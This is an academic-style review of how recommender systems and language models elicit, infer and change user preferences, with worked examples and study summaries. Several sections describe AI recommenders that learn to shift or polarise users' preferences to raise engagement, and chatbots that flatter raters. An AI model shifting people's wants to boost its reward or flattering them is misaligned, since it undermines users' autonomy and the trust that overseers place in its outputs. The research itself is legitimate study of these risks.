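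How a system asks people what they want also matters. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, had 400 people describe a feed in their own words. Half then answered an AI interviewer's questions about the feed's purpose, its topics and what makes a good post. The other half wrote a second description with more detailed instructions. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the new feed to their first one, 29% preferred the first and 23% were neutral. The detailed instructions alone produced no significant improvement. Participants rated the feeds only once, so the study doesn't show whether they would have kept using them.

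A much larger experiment combined stated satisfaction with behaviour. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes EASQ, a system that adds questionnaire answers to a short-video platform's ranking model. In a seven-day test on 5.1% of the main traffic, reported satisfaction and watch time both rose, so the two did not conflict on that platform that week. The test can't show how much people would use the platform if it ranked videos by questionnaire answers alone.

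Some researchers use "satisfaction" to mean behaviour. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) reports a week-long test of an addition to EASQ and another ranking model. Its "user satisfaction metrics" are retention, time in the app, watch time, video views, likes, follows, shares and comments. All of these could rise with either of Nora's eight-video sessions, so the gains can't establish the paper's claim of better alignment with "true user satisfaction".

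Large experiments can run for many months. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a six-month experiment with 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X. They randomly assigned each person to an unchanged feed or to one of five ranking algorithms designed mainly to reduce political hostility. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Hostility fell slightly, but people also reported slightly fewer positive experiences. The algorithms followed the researchers' aims instead of each user's wishes, and users may not want the feed that is better for society. None of these experiments ranked feeds by individual wishes alone for a large group over several months.

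### The case for trusting behaviour

Behavioural data are easy to collect in large amounts, but it is harder to get people to answer questions about what they want. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes a news service for researchers that kept its weekly surveys short and still had very low participation. At a workshop that led to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), 18 experts, including people from seven major platforms, discussed signals other than engagement. They saw much unrealised potential in these signals but listed the quantity and quality of data among the main barriers to using them. The few people who do answer surveys may also differ from those who don't.

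When asked what they want, people may say what they think they ought to want. Kim and colleagues tried to limit this by avoiding labels such as "divisive content" and by having participants build feeds for someone else. People may also describe what they aspire to watch or read. Suppose Nora asks for documentaries about architecture and then skips every one. She may be too tired for them at the end of the day, or she may have discovered that they bore her and that she was wrong about her own taste.

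People also struggle to predict what they will enjoy, especially before they have seen it. Participants in Popowski and colleagues' study tended to start with broad topics and overlook details that affected whether they liked a post. Nora would not have asked for pram reviews until long after January. By trying out posts and recording her reactions, a feed can find interests that she would never have named.

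El Malki and colleagues cite company experiments in which moving from engagement ranking to a more chronological feed reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. These falls are weak evidence that behaviour shows what users want, because people would also spend less time if the new feed were merely easier to put down.

### Why reflective answers have authority

These arguments depend on treating a stated wish as a prediction, and behaviour may well predict better what Nora will watch or even enjoy. But a wish can also be a decision about how she wants to spend her time. If she asks the app to stop showing her sleep-training arguments after eleven, a log of her watching them until one doesn't prove her wrong, because that late viewing is probably why she asked.

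This fits the endorsement account of autonomy, which gives weight to what she approves of on reflection. When she reflects, she can consider tomorrow's work, her sleep and her other plans for the evening, none of which affects whether the next video catches her attention. She also has to live with the result. A service that overrides her request because it predicts she will keep watching substitutes its judgement for hers on a matter that is mainly her business.

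This authority has limits. It is stronger when she understands the options and has had time to think than when she clicks through a survey to get rid of it. She can change her mind, so an old request shouldn't bind her forever. After thinking about it, she may decide that she wants an hour of silly videos after work, so a reflective answer doesn't have to be high-minded. Her authority also covers her own life more clearly than effects on other people, such as the political hostility that remained in the feeds built from Twitter users' ratings.

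Kim and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to establish people's "true" preferences, but argue that the answers people give when they have time to reflect come closer than their behaviour does. This is plausible for questions such as how much news Nora wants, but less plausible for whether she will like a song she has never heard.

### What surveys, regret and combined signals can settle

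Even a few surveys can show where behaviour is a good guide. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest checking whether changes that increase engagement also increase reported satisfaction. If they do, the platform can rely more on its behavioural data for that kind of content.

A survey after each session can reveal more. Take Nora's feed with a moreishness of 0.9, where she averages 14 videos. The model's formula for welfare at a given session length gives these results:

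| Videos watched | Expected welfare |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 0.7 |
| 30 | −5.7 |

If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop using. Session lengths alone would not show that pattern.

Immediate surveys are better for judging single items, while delayed surveys are better for judging a whole session or a design change. Right after a video, Nora can remember what she liked about it, but she may still be caught up in the argument. The next morning she can judge whether the evening was worth the lost sleep, but she will have forgotten most of the videos.

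Asking Nora about time she regrets can distinguish between the two eight-video feeds. If she says she wanted five videos but watched eight, the difference of three implies a moreishness of 0.75. If she says she wanted all eight, the answer implies a moreishness of zero. But minimising regret is a poor goal, because someone who never opens the app regrets no time on it. In the earlier example where moreish videos were also better, Nora's welfare was highest when she still watched about one more video than she wanted. Reported regret can also reflect a belief that scrolling is shameful, so it shares some of the problems of other self-reports.

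Some behaviour is more informative than watch time. In the model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so longer sessions combined with fewer visits suggest that the feed has become harder to stop watching and less worthwhile. If many people leave when the app suggests a break, they had probably had enough already. Both inferences depend on assumptions about which self is in control. For example, someone who follows a friend's link has not really decided to visit.

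By combining signals, a platform can use answers from the few people who respond to surveys to estimate how satisfied the many others are. This reduces the cost of surveys, but the platform still has to decide how to weigh the signals when they conflict. Suppose Nora has asked for less about sleep training, and the model predicts that she will watch the next video on it to the end and rate it highly. A combined score could still put that video first, because her request is only one of the predictors used to estimate her satisfaction.

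## Models of systems that change the preferences they measure

The two-selves model assumes that Nora's tastes are fixed, so the app only has to infer them. A real feed may also change them. The app uses Nora's profile to choose her videos. Those videos affect what she does and perhaps what she wants, and the app updates the profile from her new behaviour before choosing the next ones.

Because of this feedback loop, a recommender can make its profiles more accurate either by getting better at predicting clicks or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*). You can't tell which happened from an accuracy score. Individual users' interests can shift, or the user base can change as people who dislike the feed leave. Influencing people in this way isn't always harmful. For example,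 a good collision warning makes the driver brake, which prevents the predicted collision.

### A two-topic example

Suppose the app can show Nora cooking videos or arguments about infant sleep training. At first she finishes 50% of the cooking videos and 30% of the arguments. Each cooking video raises her finishing rate for cooking by 1 percentage point, up to 60%. Each argument raises her finishing rate for arguments by 5 points, up to 90%, because it leaves her curious about the reply. The app will show her 20 videos and count how many she finishes.

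One system looks one step ahead and picks whichever video the user is more likely to finish now. Another plans all 20 recommendations together and picks the sequence with the highest expected number of finished videos.

| System | What it shows | Videos finished | Final rate for cooking | Final rate for arguments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One step ahead | 20 cooking videos | 11.45 | 60% | 30% |
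| All 20 steps | 20 arguments | 14.10 | 50% | 90% |

The planner starts with videos that Nora will probably skip. It catches up with the other system after 11 videos and is ahead from the twelfth. It can do this without being programmed to change her interests, as long as it has data showing that people who see many arguments go on to finish most of them.

The one-step system has no incentive to change Nora's preferences, but it still raises her rate for cooking by 10 points. If she had started at 51% for arguments, it would have shown her only arguments and raised that rate to 90% after eight videos.

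In the planner's case, a profile that lists infant sleep as Nora's main interest would accurately record her behaviour, and her later viewing would keep confirming it.

### How a short-sighted system can act like a planner

A system built to look only one step ahead may not behave that way. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game in which a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. A program that learns only from its immediate reward should therefore defect, and in the basic version of the game, programs almost always did.

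The researchers then added an outer process that trained many copies of the program side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large groups of copies, the programs often cooperated, even though their immediate rewards had not changed. The outer process had favoured copies that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation. Even without this process, Q-learning, a common trial-and-error method, kept cooperating in three of five runs.

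The same thing happened in a simulated news feed. The researchers designed its readers to become more interested in whatever topic the system put at the top, so their interests drifted with or without the outer process. With the outer process, however, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and readers' interests moved faster and further. Rotating the copies between groups of users, so that none benefited from the changes it had caused, largely solved the problem in the simple game but not in the news feed.

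A company might create a similar outer process without meaning to. If it runs several versions of a feed for a month and keeps the one with the most engagement, it may select the version that changed users in the way that most increased engagement, even if every version optimizes only for the next video.

### A simulated feed that polarises its readers

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a system that plans ahead. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over many steps. Their recommender shows a simulated reader 30 articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a reward for each click. A "strong left" reader begins with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Each time readers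 see an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

With left-wing readers, the trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring their politics. In the second quarter, it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. By the second half, these readers had moved further left, and the system showed them left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing readers. Centrist readers did not become more polarised in the simulation, and the system showed them what they already liked.

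The polarising strategy earned surprisingly little more reward than a crude rule that recommended at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with the most successful source. Yet training produced it every time the researchers repeated the process.

Kasirzadeh and Evans used a form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best strategy, so their result follows from the polarisation rule they wrote into the simulation. They acknowledge that the simulation shows such behaviour is possible but reveals much less about how it would appear on a real platform.

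As a possible remedy, they also discuss rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model of the reader's preferences would predict, instead of the clicks it actually gets. The system would then gain no reward by changing the reader's preferences. But if that model dated from January, Nora's app would still be recommending train journeys after she had become interested in babies for reasons of her own. To avoid the incentive and still keep up with the reader, the system would have to separate the changes it caused from the rest.

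### Estimating and penalising induced shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, made the first detailed attempt to do this. They propose that a company check a new feed before launching it:

1. Train a model on past feeds and choices to estimate what each user wants and predict what she will choose next.
2. Use the model to simulate how users' wants would develop under the new feed.
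3. Compare the result with the wants they started with, and with the wants they would have developed under a feed that picks items at random.
4. Penalise the new feed during training for moving users away from either.

Real people's preferences can't be observed directly, so the researchers tested the method on simulated users. Each user's preference is represented as a direction on a circle, and most users start near 130 degrees. They gradually adopt preferences that suit the content they expect to see, while trying to stay close to their current ones. Users whose preferences lie in some parts of the circle choose more predictably, which makes them easier to satisfy. A system that plans ahead can therefore gain by shifting users' preferences toward those parts.

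The table shows how well the items that users chose fitted three sets of wants. Higher is better.

| System | Wants at the time | Initial wants | Wants under a random feed | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Planning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Planning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

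Without the penalty, the planner produced the most engagement, but its users came to choose things their earlier selves would not have valued. The one-step system had a similar but smaller effect. The penalty brought the planner's users much closer to both comparisons.

Carroll and colleagues describe engagement as slightly lower, but it fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a 30% drop that a company is unlikely to consider slight. The penalised planner also had an advantage on the sum of the three scores, because the researchers trained it to maximise them with equal weight. Its recommendations matched what users wanted at the start better than what they wanted at the time, which may not be a strength in a system that is supposed to follow people as they change.

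These scores come from systems trained and evaluated with full access to the simulated users' internal states. A company would have only its learned model, so the researchers also trained systems using that model alone. The true sums were then 3.36 without the penalty and 15.52 with it, while the learned model's estimates were 7.17 and 15.15. The model ranked the two systems correctly but greatly overestimated the score of the one without the penalty, which changed users' preferences more. When that system was scored against what users would want under a random feed, the model's estimate was +1.48 and the true value was −1.83. One likely reason for the overestimates is that this system led users into situations that were rare in the model's training data.

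### Eight objectives for a person who changes

The penalty assumes that a person's initial wants and the wants they would have under a random feed are reasonable standards. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines whether any standard works when a person's wants can change.

The dynamic reward Markov decision process extends the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of step-by-step decisions. A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for moving between states, and a reward function that scores each step. In the dynamic reward version, the reward function depends on the person's "cognitive state", θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change both the world and θ, so it can change the standard by which she judges that action.

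In the paper's main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first one scores −100 and turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He then wants more, and each further one scores +100. After three steps the total is +100, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him.

Three of the objectives they compare differ only in whose wants score each step:

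- Real-time reward: Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)
- Initial reward: Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)
- Final reward: Σ R_θ_H(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Here s is the state, a is the action, and H is the end of the period. The table lists all eight.

| Objective | What it maximises | Main problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | Satisfaction of the person's wants at each moment | Rewards converting Bob |
| Final reward | Satisfaction by the wants he ends up with | Ignores what he wanted before, so even a single step is enough to justify converting him |
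| Initial reward | Satisfaction by the wants he starts with | Holds him to views he may have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | Satisfaction by the wants he would have had without the system | Gives no credit for helping him improve on those wants |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but only if his wants develop exactly as they would have without the system | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
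| Myopic reward | Satisfaction at the next step only | Ignores later harm and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | Satisfaction by one set of wants that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | An efficient policy that is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of wants he could come to have | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

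A system that serves a user's initial wants can still change them. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although becoming one will make him hate it. A system that serves his initial wants encourages him to write, and keeps encouraging him when he is miserable. The example is also a counterexample to the natural shifts objective, because without the system he would have kept the ambition and never acted on it.

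A myopic system, which plans only one step ahead, always chooses a misleading headline because it gets a click now and loses the reader's trust only later. A system that planned further ahead would avoid it, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning. But longer planning also makes more kinds of influence possible and gives their benefits more time to outweigh their drawbacks. Carroll and colleagues study a simple class of cases in which a person can change from one set of wants to another but not back. They prove that, over a long enough period, real-time reward favours influence whenever the person's average score would be higher after the change.

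Their definition of an incentive for influence is broad. A system has one whenever every policy that is best by a given objective changes how the person's preferences develop, compared with the system doing nothing. By that definition, the one-step feed in the two-topic example also has an incentive, because its best choice raises Nora's interest in cooking. In a narrower sense, a system has an incentive only if the change in preferences itself improves its score.

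The paper argues that current training methods already resemble some of these objectives. Training recommenders for long-term engagement is close to optimizing real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Companies also train chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, which is closer to final reward and may help explain why chatbots flatter the people who rate them.

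### Limiting influence instead of forbidding it

Kanwal and Tran (2026) build on this framework in *Constructive Alignment*. They object that doing nothing always passes ParetoUD's test, so ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing in real settings. They regard influence on preferences as unavoidable and not bad in itself, and propose to let a system pursue a person's well-being within limits. The system should avoid setting her short-term wants against her deeper values, leave her with a history she later endorses, and not make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

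They also set a budget for influence. Let π be the system's policy and π₀ a baseline policy. The influence at time t is the distance d between the person's expected preferences under each:

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

The sum of Δ(t) over the whole period must not exceed a budget B, and no single Δ(t) may exceed a limit δ.

The formula compares averages, so it can miss some influence. If a feed were equally likely to push a user to either of two political extremes, her expected position could match the baseline, and the measured influence would be zero. Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but it limits the size of the gap at each moment, so it allows a sudden jump to just below δ. They present the framework as a sketch and leave others to choose the baseline, the distance measure and the limits.

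Other researchers have modelled how users can protect themselves. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) shows mathematically that people who understand a feed's influence can limit how far it shifts their opinions by consuming less of it, while still getting some benefit. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), by the same researchers, extends the analysis to feeds that also draw on a person's social network. To protect herself this way, a user has to ignore some recommendations she might have enjoyed. The approach also assumes that she notices the influence and can resist it, which can be hard late at night.

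### Whose wants should judge a change

Judging a feed by Nora's earlier preferences protects her from a system that would change them. But in January she had no view on prams, and if she has a baby in the autumn, a feed based on her January preferences would be useless. Judging it by her later preferences has the advantage that she is the one living with them. But by that standard, any influence that changes her preferences effectively enough would be acceptable, including the kind that converted Bob.

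Comparing each system with a neutral baseline seems to avoid both problems, but the result depends heavily on which baseline the analyst chooses. In the two-topic example, a random feed would show about ten videos on each topic, which would take Nora to 60% for cooking and 80% for arguments. The table shows how far each system moves her from those percentages, and from where she would be without the app.

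| Comparison | One-step feed | Planning feed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No app | Cooking +10 points | Arguments +60 points |
| Random feed | Arguments −50 points | Arguments +10, cooking −10 points |

If the baseline is no app, the planner influences the user much more than the harmless-looking cooking feed does, but if the baseline is a random feed, the cooking feed has much more influence, because it leaves out arguments that random selection would have shown her. A random feed is itself a recommender, and in Carroll and colleagues' 2022 simulation it also shifted users' preferences, towards the opposite region from the one favoured by the engagement-based feeds. The researchers' ideal baseline was how preferences would develop in someone who could see and process all the available content. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so they used random selection instead.

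Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right baseline depends on the setting, and that for a teaching system it might be a human tutor. They also warn that leaving someone alone is a poor baseline if she is already heading towards addiction or violence.

The remaining option is to judge how the change came about, which the formal models leave out. Carroll and colleagues note that the influence can look desirable in a different story with exactly the same mathematics as Bob's. For example, a system might nag Bob into exercising, which he hates at first but comes to love. The numbers could be identical in both cases, so whatever makes one worse must be missing from the model, such as whether the system misled him.

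Some preference changes are easy to assess by how they happened. If Nora drops a sleep method because she learns that it is unsafe, her new preference is better informed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes systems that aim for such informed preferences, but calls this only a partial solution. When people's values change through drift, choice or a transforming experience, the new values need not be better informed than the old ones. Becoming a parent could change what Nora cares about without correcting any mistake. I think the process of change is still the best guide to whether an influence was acceptable, and comparisons with a baseline are useful for measuring how large the influence was.

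### When influence becomes manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) give an influential account of bad process in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. They define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. It can cost people money, but they consider the threat to autonomy the deeper harm. Their longer paper, *Online Manipulation* (2019), opens with press reports that Facebook let advertisers reach teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless" and "insecure". An inferred profile makes such targeting possible because it can indicate both what a person's weakness is and when she is vulnerable.

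The planning feed could fit this definition. Nora knows the app recommends videos, but she doesn't know that it is showing her arguments now because they will make her finish more of them later. If the method works because she is tired, it also exploits a weakness. It is less clear who is manipulating her, because the company's staff may know only that engagement rose.

A rival account holds that manipulation need not be hidden. If the app displayed a notice saying that it chooses late-night videos to keep tired people watching, many people would still call it manipulative. On this account, manipulation is careless influence, meaning that the manipulator wants an effect and does not care whether the method gives the other person a good reason to act. This describes a feed built only to maximise engagement rather well, but the definition may be too broad. A feed that ranks recipes by clicks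 also does so regardless of whether it gives people good reasons to act, but few people would call it manipulative.

A common objection to both accounts is that all recommendation influences people. Any order of videos, even a random or chronological one, makes some more likely to be seen than others, so no feed can be free of influence. But some kinds of influence can still be less acceptable than others. All teachers influence their pupils, for example, but it is still wrong for a teacher to lie to them.

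Kasirzadeh and Evans offer a test that doesn't require finding a neutral feed. They ask what the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on what users want. In the two-topic example, Nora's rates would stay at 50% and 30%, and both systems would show cooking. The one-step feed passes because it shows cooking anyway, while the planner fails because it chooses arguments only because they change her preferences. The test detects systems that exploit their influence on preferences, but not drift that happens as a side effect. A company could run it only in simulation.

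Krueger and colleagues add that removing a system's incentive to change people differs from giving it an incentive to keep them the same. They often prefer removing the incentive, because people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments and evidence.

### What simulated users cannot show

These models can show that a certain objective would favour changing people if they responded in a certain way, but not whether people do respond that way, or how strongly. In the two-topic example, I chose the 5-point effect of each argument. If the effect were 1 point, the planner would show Nora 20 cooking videos, just like the one-step system. Kasirzadeh and Evans likewise assumed their polarisation effect, and Carroll and colleagues designed a setting in which a planner would gain by changing users' preferences.

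Language models used as simulated users have biases of their own. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such models predict the behaviour of 200 real users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, over three months. The simulated users were more active, more positive and more alike than the real ones. A simulation with those faults could easily fail to show that a feed drives people away or splits them into hostile groups. The best model tested was Claude Opus 4.5, and newer ones may do better.

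The real users' interests also changed faster than those of invented users in another dataset. From one day to the next, the sets of topics differed by an average of 0.63 for the real users and 0.17 for the invented users, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). Some of this gap may come from comparing different kinds of data, since a video platform keeps showing people new topics.

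Researchers can also train a simulator on real logs, as in *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026). To check that its simulator responds to changing preferences, the paper altered users' histories, for example by turning five-star ratings into one-star ratings. Predicted interest in similar items fell sharply. The simulator therefore reacts in a sensible direction, but the test included no real people whose opinions had changed that way. The paper describes the simulator as a useful proxy for training, not an oracle.

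Even a simulator that predicted every choice correctly would leave some uncertainty about what users want, because different preferences can produce the same choices. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this, and had to assume they knew how their users turned preferences into choices. A company could give a new feed to a small random group and check whether they behave as the simulation predicted. If they did, the company would still not know whether Nora had come to care about infant sleep or had only become worse at putting down her phone.

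## Experiments and audits on whether profiles change what people want

Experiments with real people do not have to assume how strongly a feed or a message affects its audience. Researchers have run many of them, but most measure something short of a change in what people want. The results fall into four kinds:

- **A changed rating:** Nora gives a film four stars instead of three.
- **A changed choice:** she clicks, buys, plays or donates when she otherwise would not have.
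- **A changed opinion:** she answers a question about politics or the world differently.
- **A lasting preference shift:** she still wants something different after the influence has stopped.

A profile can influence what people buy without changing what they want. An advertisement that reaches someone on the right day may sell them a pram without making them care about prams. To show that profiles caused a lasting shift, researchers would have to use them to target a random half of their participants, stop, and ask everyone weeks later what they want.

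### Ratings drift towards the prediction

Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences*, tested whether altering the star ratings a recommender predicted for people changed the ratings they gave. In the first of three laboratory experiments, 206 people watched the same sitcom episode. The researchers also showed most of them a made-up prediction of how many stars they would give it.

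| When people saw the prediction | Average rating after "1.5 stars" | Average rating after "4.5 stars" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before watching | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| After watching | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| Before watching, from a system "in its early stages" | 2.83 | 3.08 |

People who saw no prediction gave the episode 3.22 stars. The prediction had about the same effect whether people saw it before or after the episode, so it probably influenced the rating they picked rather than how much they enjoyed watching. When the researchers described the system as unfinished, the gap fell from 0.70 stars to 0.25 and was no longer statistically significant, which suggests people give a prediction less weight when they trust it less.

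The second experiment raised or lowered a working recommender's real predictions by 1.5 stars. In the third, which used jokes, each star added to a prediction raised the average rating by about 0.35 stars. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) reviews this and later work and gives 0.35 as the general figure. In the two television experiments, the shift works out to only about 0.2 stars for each star of difference between the predictions.

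The bias also makes a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose Nora would have given a film three stars, but the app predicts four and she gives it 3.35. The app's error appears to be 0.65 stars instead of 1, and the app then learns from a rating it partly caused.

However, the effect doesn't require a profile. In an experiment with jokes, showing people the average rating from other users biased their own ratings about as much as showing them a personalised prediction. Lists of top recommendations without star ratings had no detectable effect on how people rated the items, so a video app that shows Nora no predicted score may not influence her ratings in this way. According to the review, researchers had done little to test whether the bias lasts even a day.

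### Prices and playlists

Predictions can change choices as well as ratings. In experiments that Adomavicius and colleagues describe in their review, people said how much they would pay for a song, up to 99 cents. Raising the predicted rating by one star raised the amount they offered by almost 20%, even though everyone had to listen to a sample first. Because participants could buy the songs, careless answers are a less likely explanation than they are for ratings. But the experiments measured a single purchase, so they can't show whether anyone came to like the music more.

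Liang and Willemsen (2022) looked for longer-term effects in *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior*. Spotify users chose a genre to explore from a list that put the least familiar ones first. The researchers randomly assigned some users to start with a playlist of songs from the genre that suited their existing taste, and others to start with songs typical of the genre. From the second session, everyone could use a slider to move between the two kinds of playlist.

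The starting playlist shifted where people set the slider a week later by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the effect faded in later sessions. After six weeks, the most-played tracks of the 251 people who finished were closer to the chosen genre than their tracks at the start, by 0.034 on a measure that ran from 0 to about 1.

There are simpler explanations for this apparent preference shift. Participants were supposed to listen to the playlists, and those plays could have changed their most-played tracks. The people who used Spotify less often showed the largest changes, as one would expect if the playlists made up more of their listening. People who pick a genre unusually far from their recent listening will also tend to look closer to it later by chance, and the study had no group without the tool for comparison.

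The random assignment provides better evidence. Six weeks later, listening data showed that people who started with the typical songs had moved further towards the genre than those who started with songs suited to their taste (p < 0.05). The starting playlist therefore seems to have had some effect on listening, even though its effect on the slider had gone. The tool was still supplying playlists then, so the result counts as a changed choice. To find a lasting shift, the researchers would have had to check again after people stopped using the tool.

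### Personality-matched advertising on Facebook

The best-known experiments on advertising to inferred personalities are now mostly of historical interest. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) describes three campaigns that together reached 3.7 million people. Facebook let advertisers target people by their Likes but not by personality, so the researchers used Likes as a substitute. From a database of Facebook users who had taken a personality test, they picked Likes typical of introverts, such as *Stargate*, and of extraverts, such as "Making People Laugh".

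The largest campaign advertised a British beauty shop to women in both groups, using some advertisements designed for introverts and others designed for extraverts. The table gives purchases per 100,000 women reached, calculated from the published totals.

| Audience | Matching advertisement | Mismatched advertisement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Introverts | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Extraverts | 14.4 | 11.4 |

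Overall, women who saw a matching advertisement were 1.54 times as likely to buy something, which is about 5 extra purchases for every 100,000 women. They were no more likely to click, and among extraverts alone the difference in purchases could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.09).

The second campaign advertised a crossword app to people who scored high or low on openness to new experiences. About 0.66% of those who saw a matching advertisement installed the app, compared with 0.51% of the others. In the third, a gentler text aimed at introverts sold a puzzle game better than the company's usual text. This is weaker evidence that matching helps, because the gentler text might have worked better on anyone.

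In 2018 Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected that Facebook had not assigned the advertisements at random. Its delivery system learns who is likely to respond to each advertisement and shows that advertisement to more people like them. *The A-B Test Deception* calls this "divergent delivery" and explains that it also undermines the testing tools that platforms offer to advertisers.

Uneven delivery could produce a large difference in purchase rates even if neither advertisement persuaded anyone. Suppose half of the introverts buy make-up online at a rate of 20 purchases per 100,000 and the other half at a rate of 4, whichever advertisement they see. If the frequent buyers are three-quarters of the audience for one advertisement and one-quarter of the audience for the other, the purchase rates will be 16 and 8, almost exactly the figures for introverts in the table.

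Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results. To produce the whole pattern, the delivery system would have had to find more buyers for one advertisement among introverts and more for the other among extraverts. That makes it less likely that optimisation explains the whole result, but the audiences may still have differed. In the crossword campaign, the matching advertisement reached 18,210 people low in openness and the mismatched one reached 8,926. Different budgets might explain those totals, but nothing ensured that the two groups were alike. The campaigns are therefore some evidence that matching can affect purchases, but poor evidence of the size of the effect.

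Non-random ad delivery is still a problem. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions*, a 2026 study that delivered videos as advertisements, found signs that Meta had not distributed them at random. *Independently testing prosocial interventions* (2025) warns of the same problem and describes how to avoid it by assigning whole geographical districts to each advertisement.

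*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) tested people's responses to real political advertisements from Facebook, which a language model had scored for their appeal to people high or low in openness. People rated advertisements that matched their personality as more persuasive than those that didn't, even when a pop-up warned them about the targeting. These ratings don't show that the advertisements changed anyone's mind.

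### Language models with personal data

Besides choosing from a set of advertisements, a chatbot can adapt its argument to the person it is talking to. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received personal facts about the participants, such as age, gender and political affiliation.

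When GPT-4 had personal information about the people it debated, they had 81.7% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people who debated a human (95% confidence interval 26.3% to 161.4%). Without that information, the odds were 21.3% higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. The journal version, published in 2025 with 900 participants, reports almost the same result for GPT-4 with personal information.

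Both figures compare GPT-4 with human debaters, so neither directly measures the effect of the personal data. Dividing one set of odds by the other suggests that the data increased the odds by about 50%. But the preprint had only 150 debates in each condition, so the true increase could be much smaller.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested personalisation on a much larger scale. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, most of which tried to persuade them on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Some models were given a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it. Others were also trained on nine facts about participants, such as age and party affiliation, or used those facts to choose replies.

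| Change to the model | Extra persuasion (points out of 100) |
| --- | --- |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of a basic instruction to persuade | 2.29 |
| Picking each reply with a system trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.32 |

Personalisation had a statistically reliable effect, but it never added more than one point with any method in any experiment. Conversations with only the basic instruction had a much larger effect, moving people by 8.34 points compared with a control group.

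The two studies' estimates of the effect differ in size, even after allowing for their different measures. A 50% increase in odds corresponds to roughly 0.2 standard deviations. If answers in the larger study had a standard deviation of 15 to 25 points, 0.43 points corresponds to 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. Chance could explain much of this gap, since the smaller study's estimate is imprecise. The format may also matter, because people explain what they think in an open conversation, so a model can respond to their reasons without a profile.

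The larger study is the better guide to what a few personal facts add to a political conversation. In both studies, participants supplied the facts themselves, and the topics were political and social issues rather than things to buy or watch. Neither study used a profile built from months of behaviour, such as a person's search history. A chatbot might gain more from that kind of profile, or might not.

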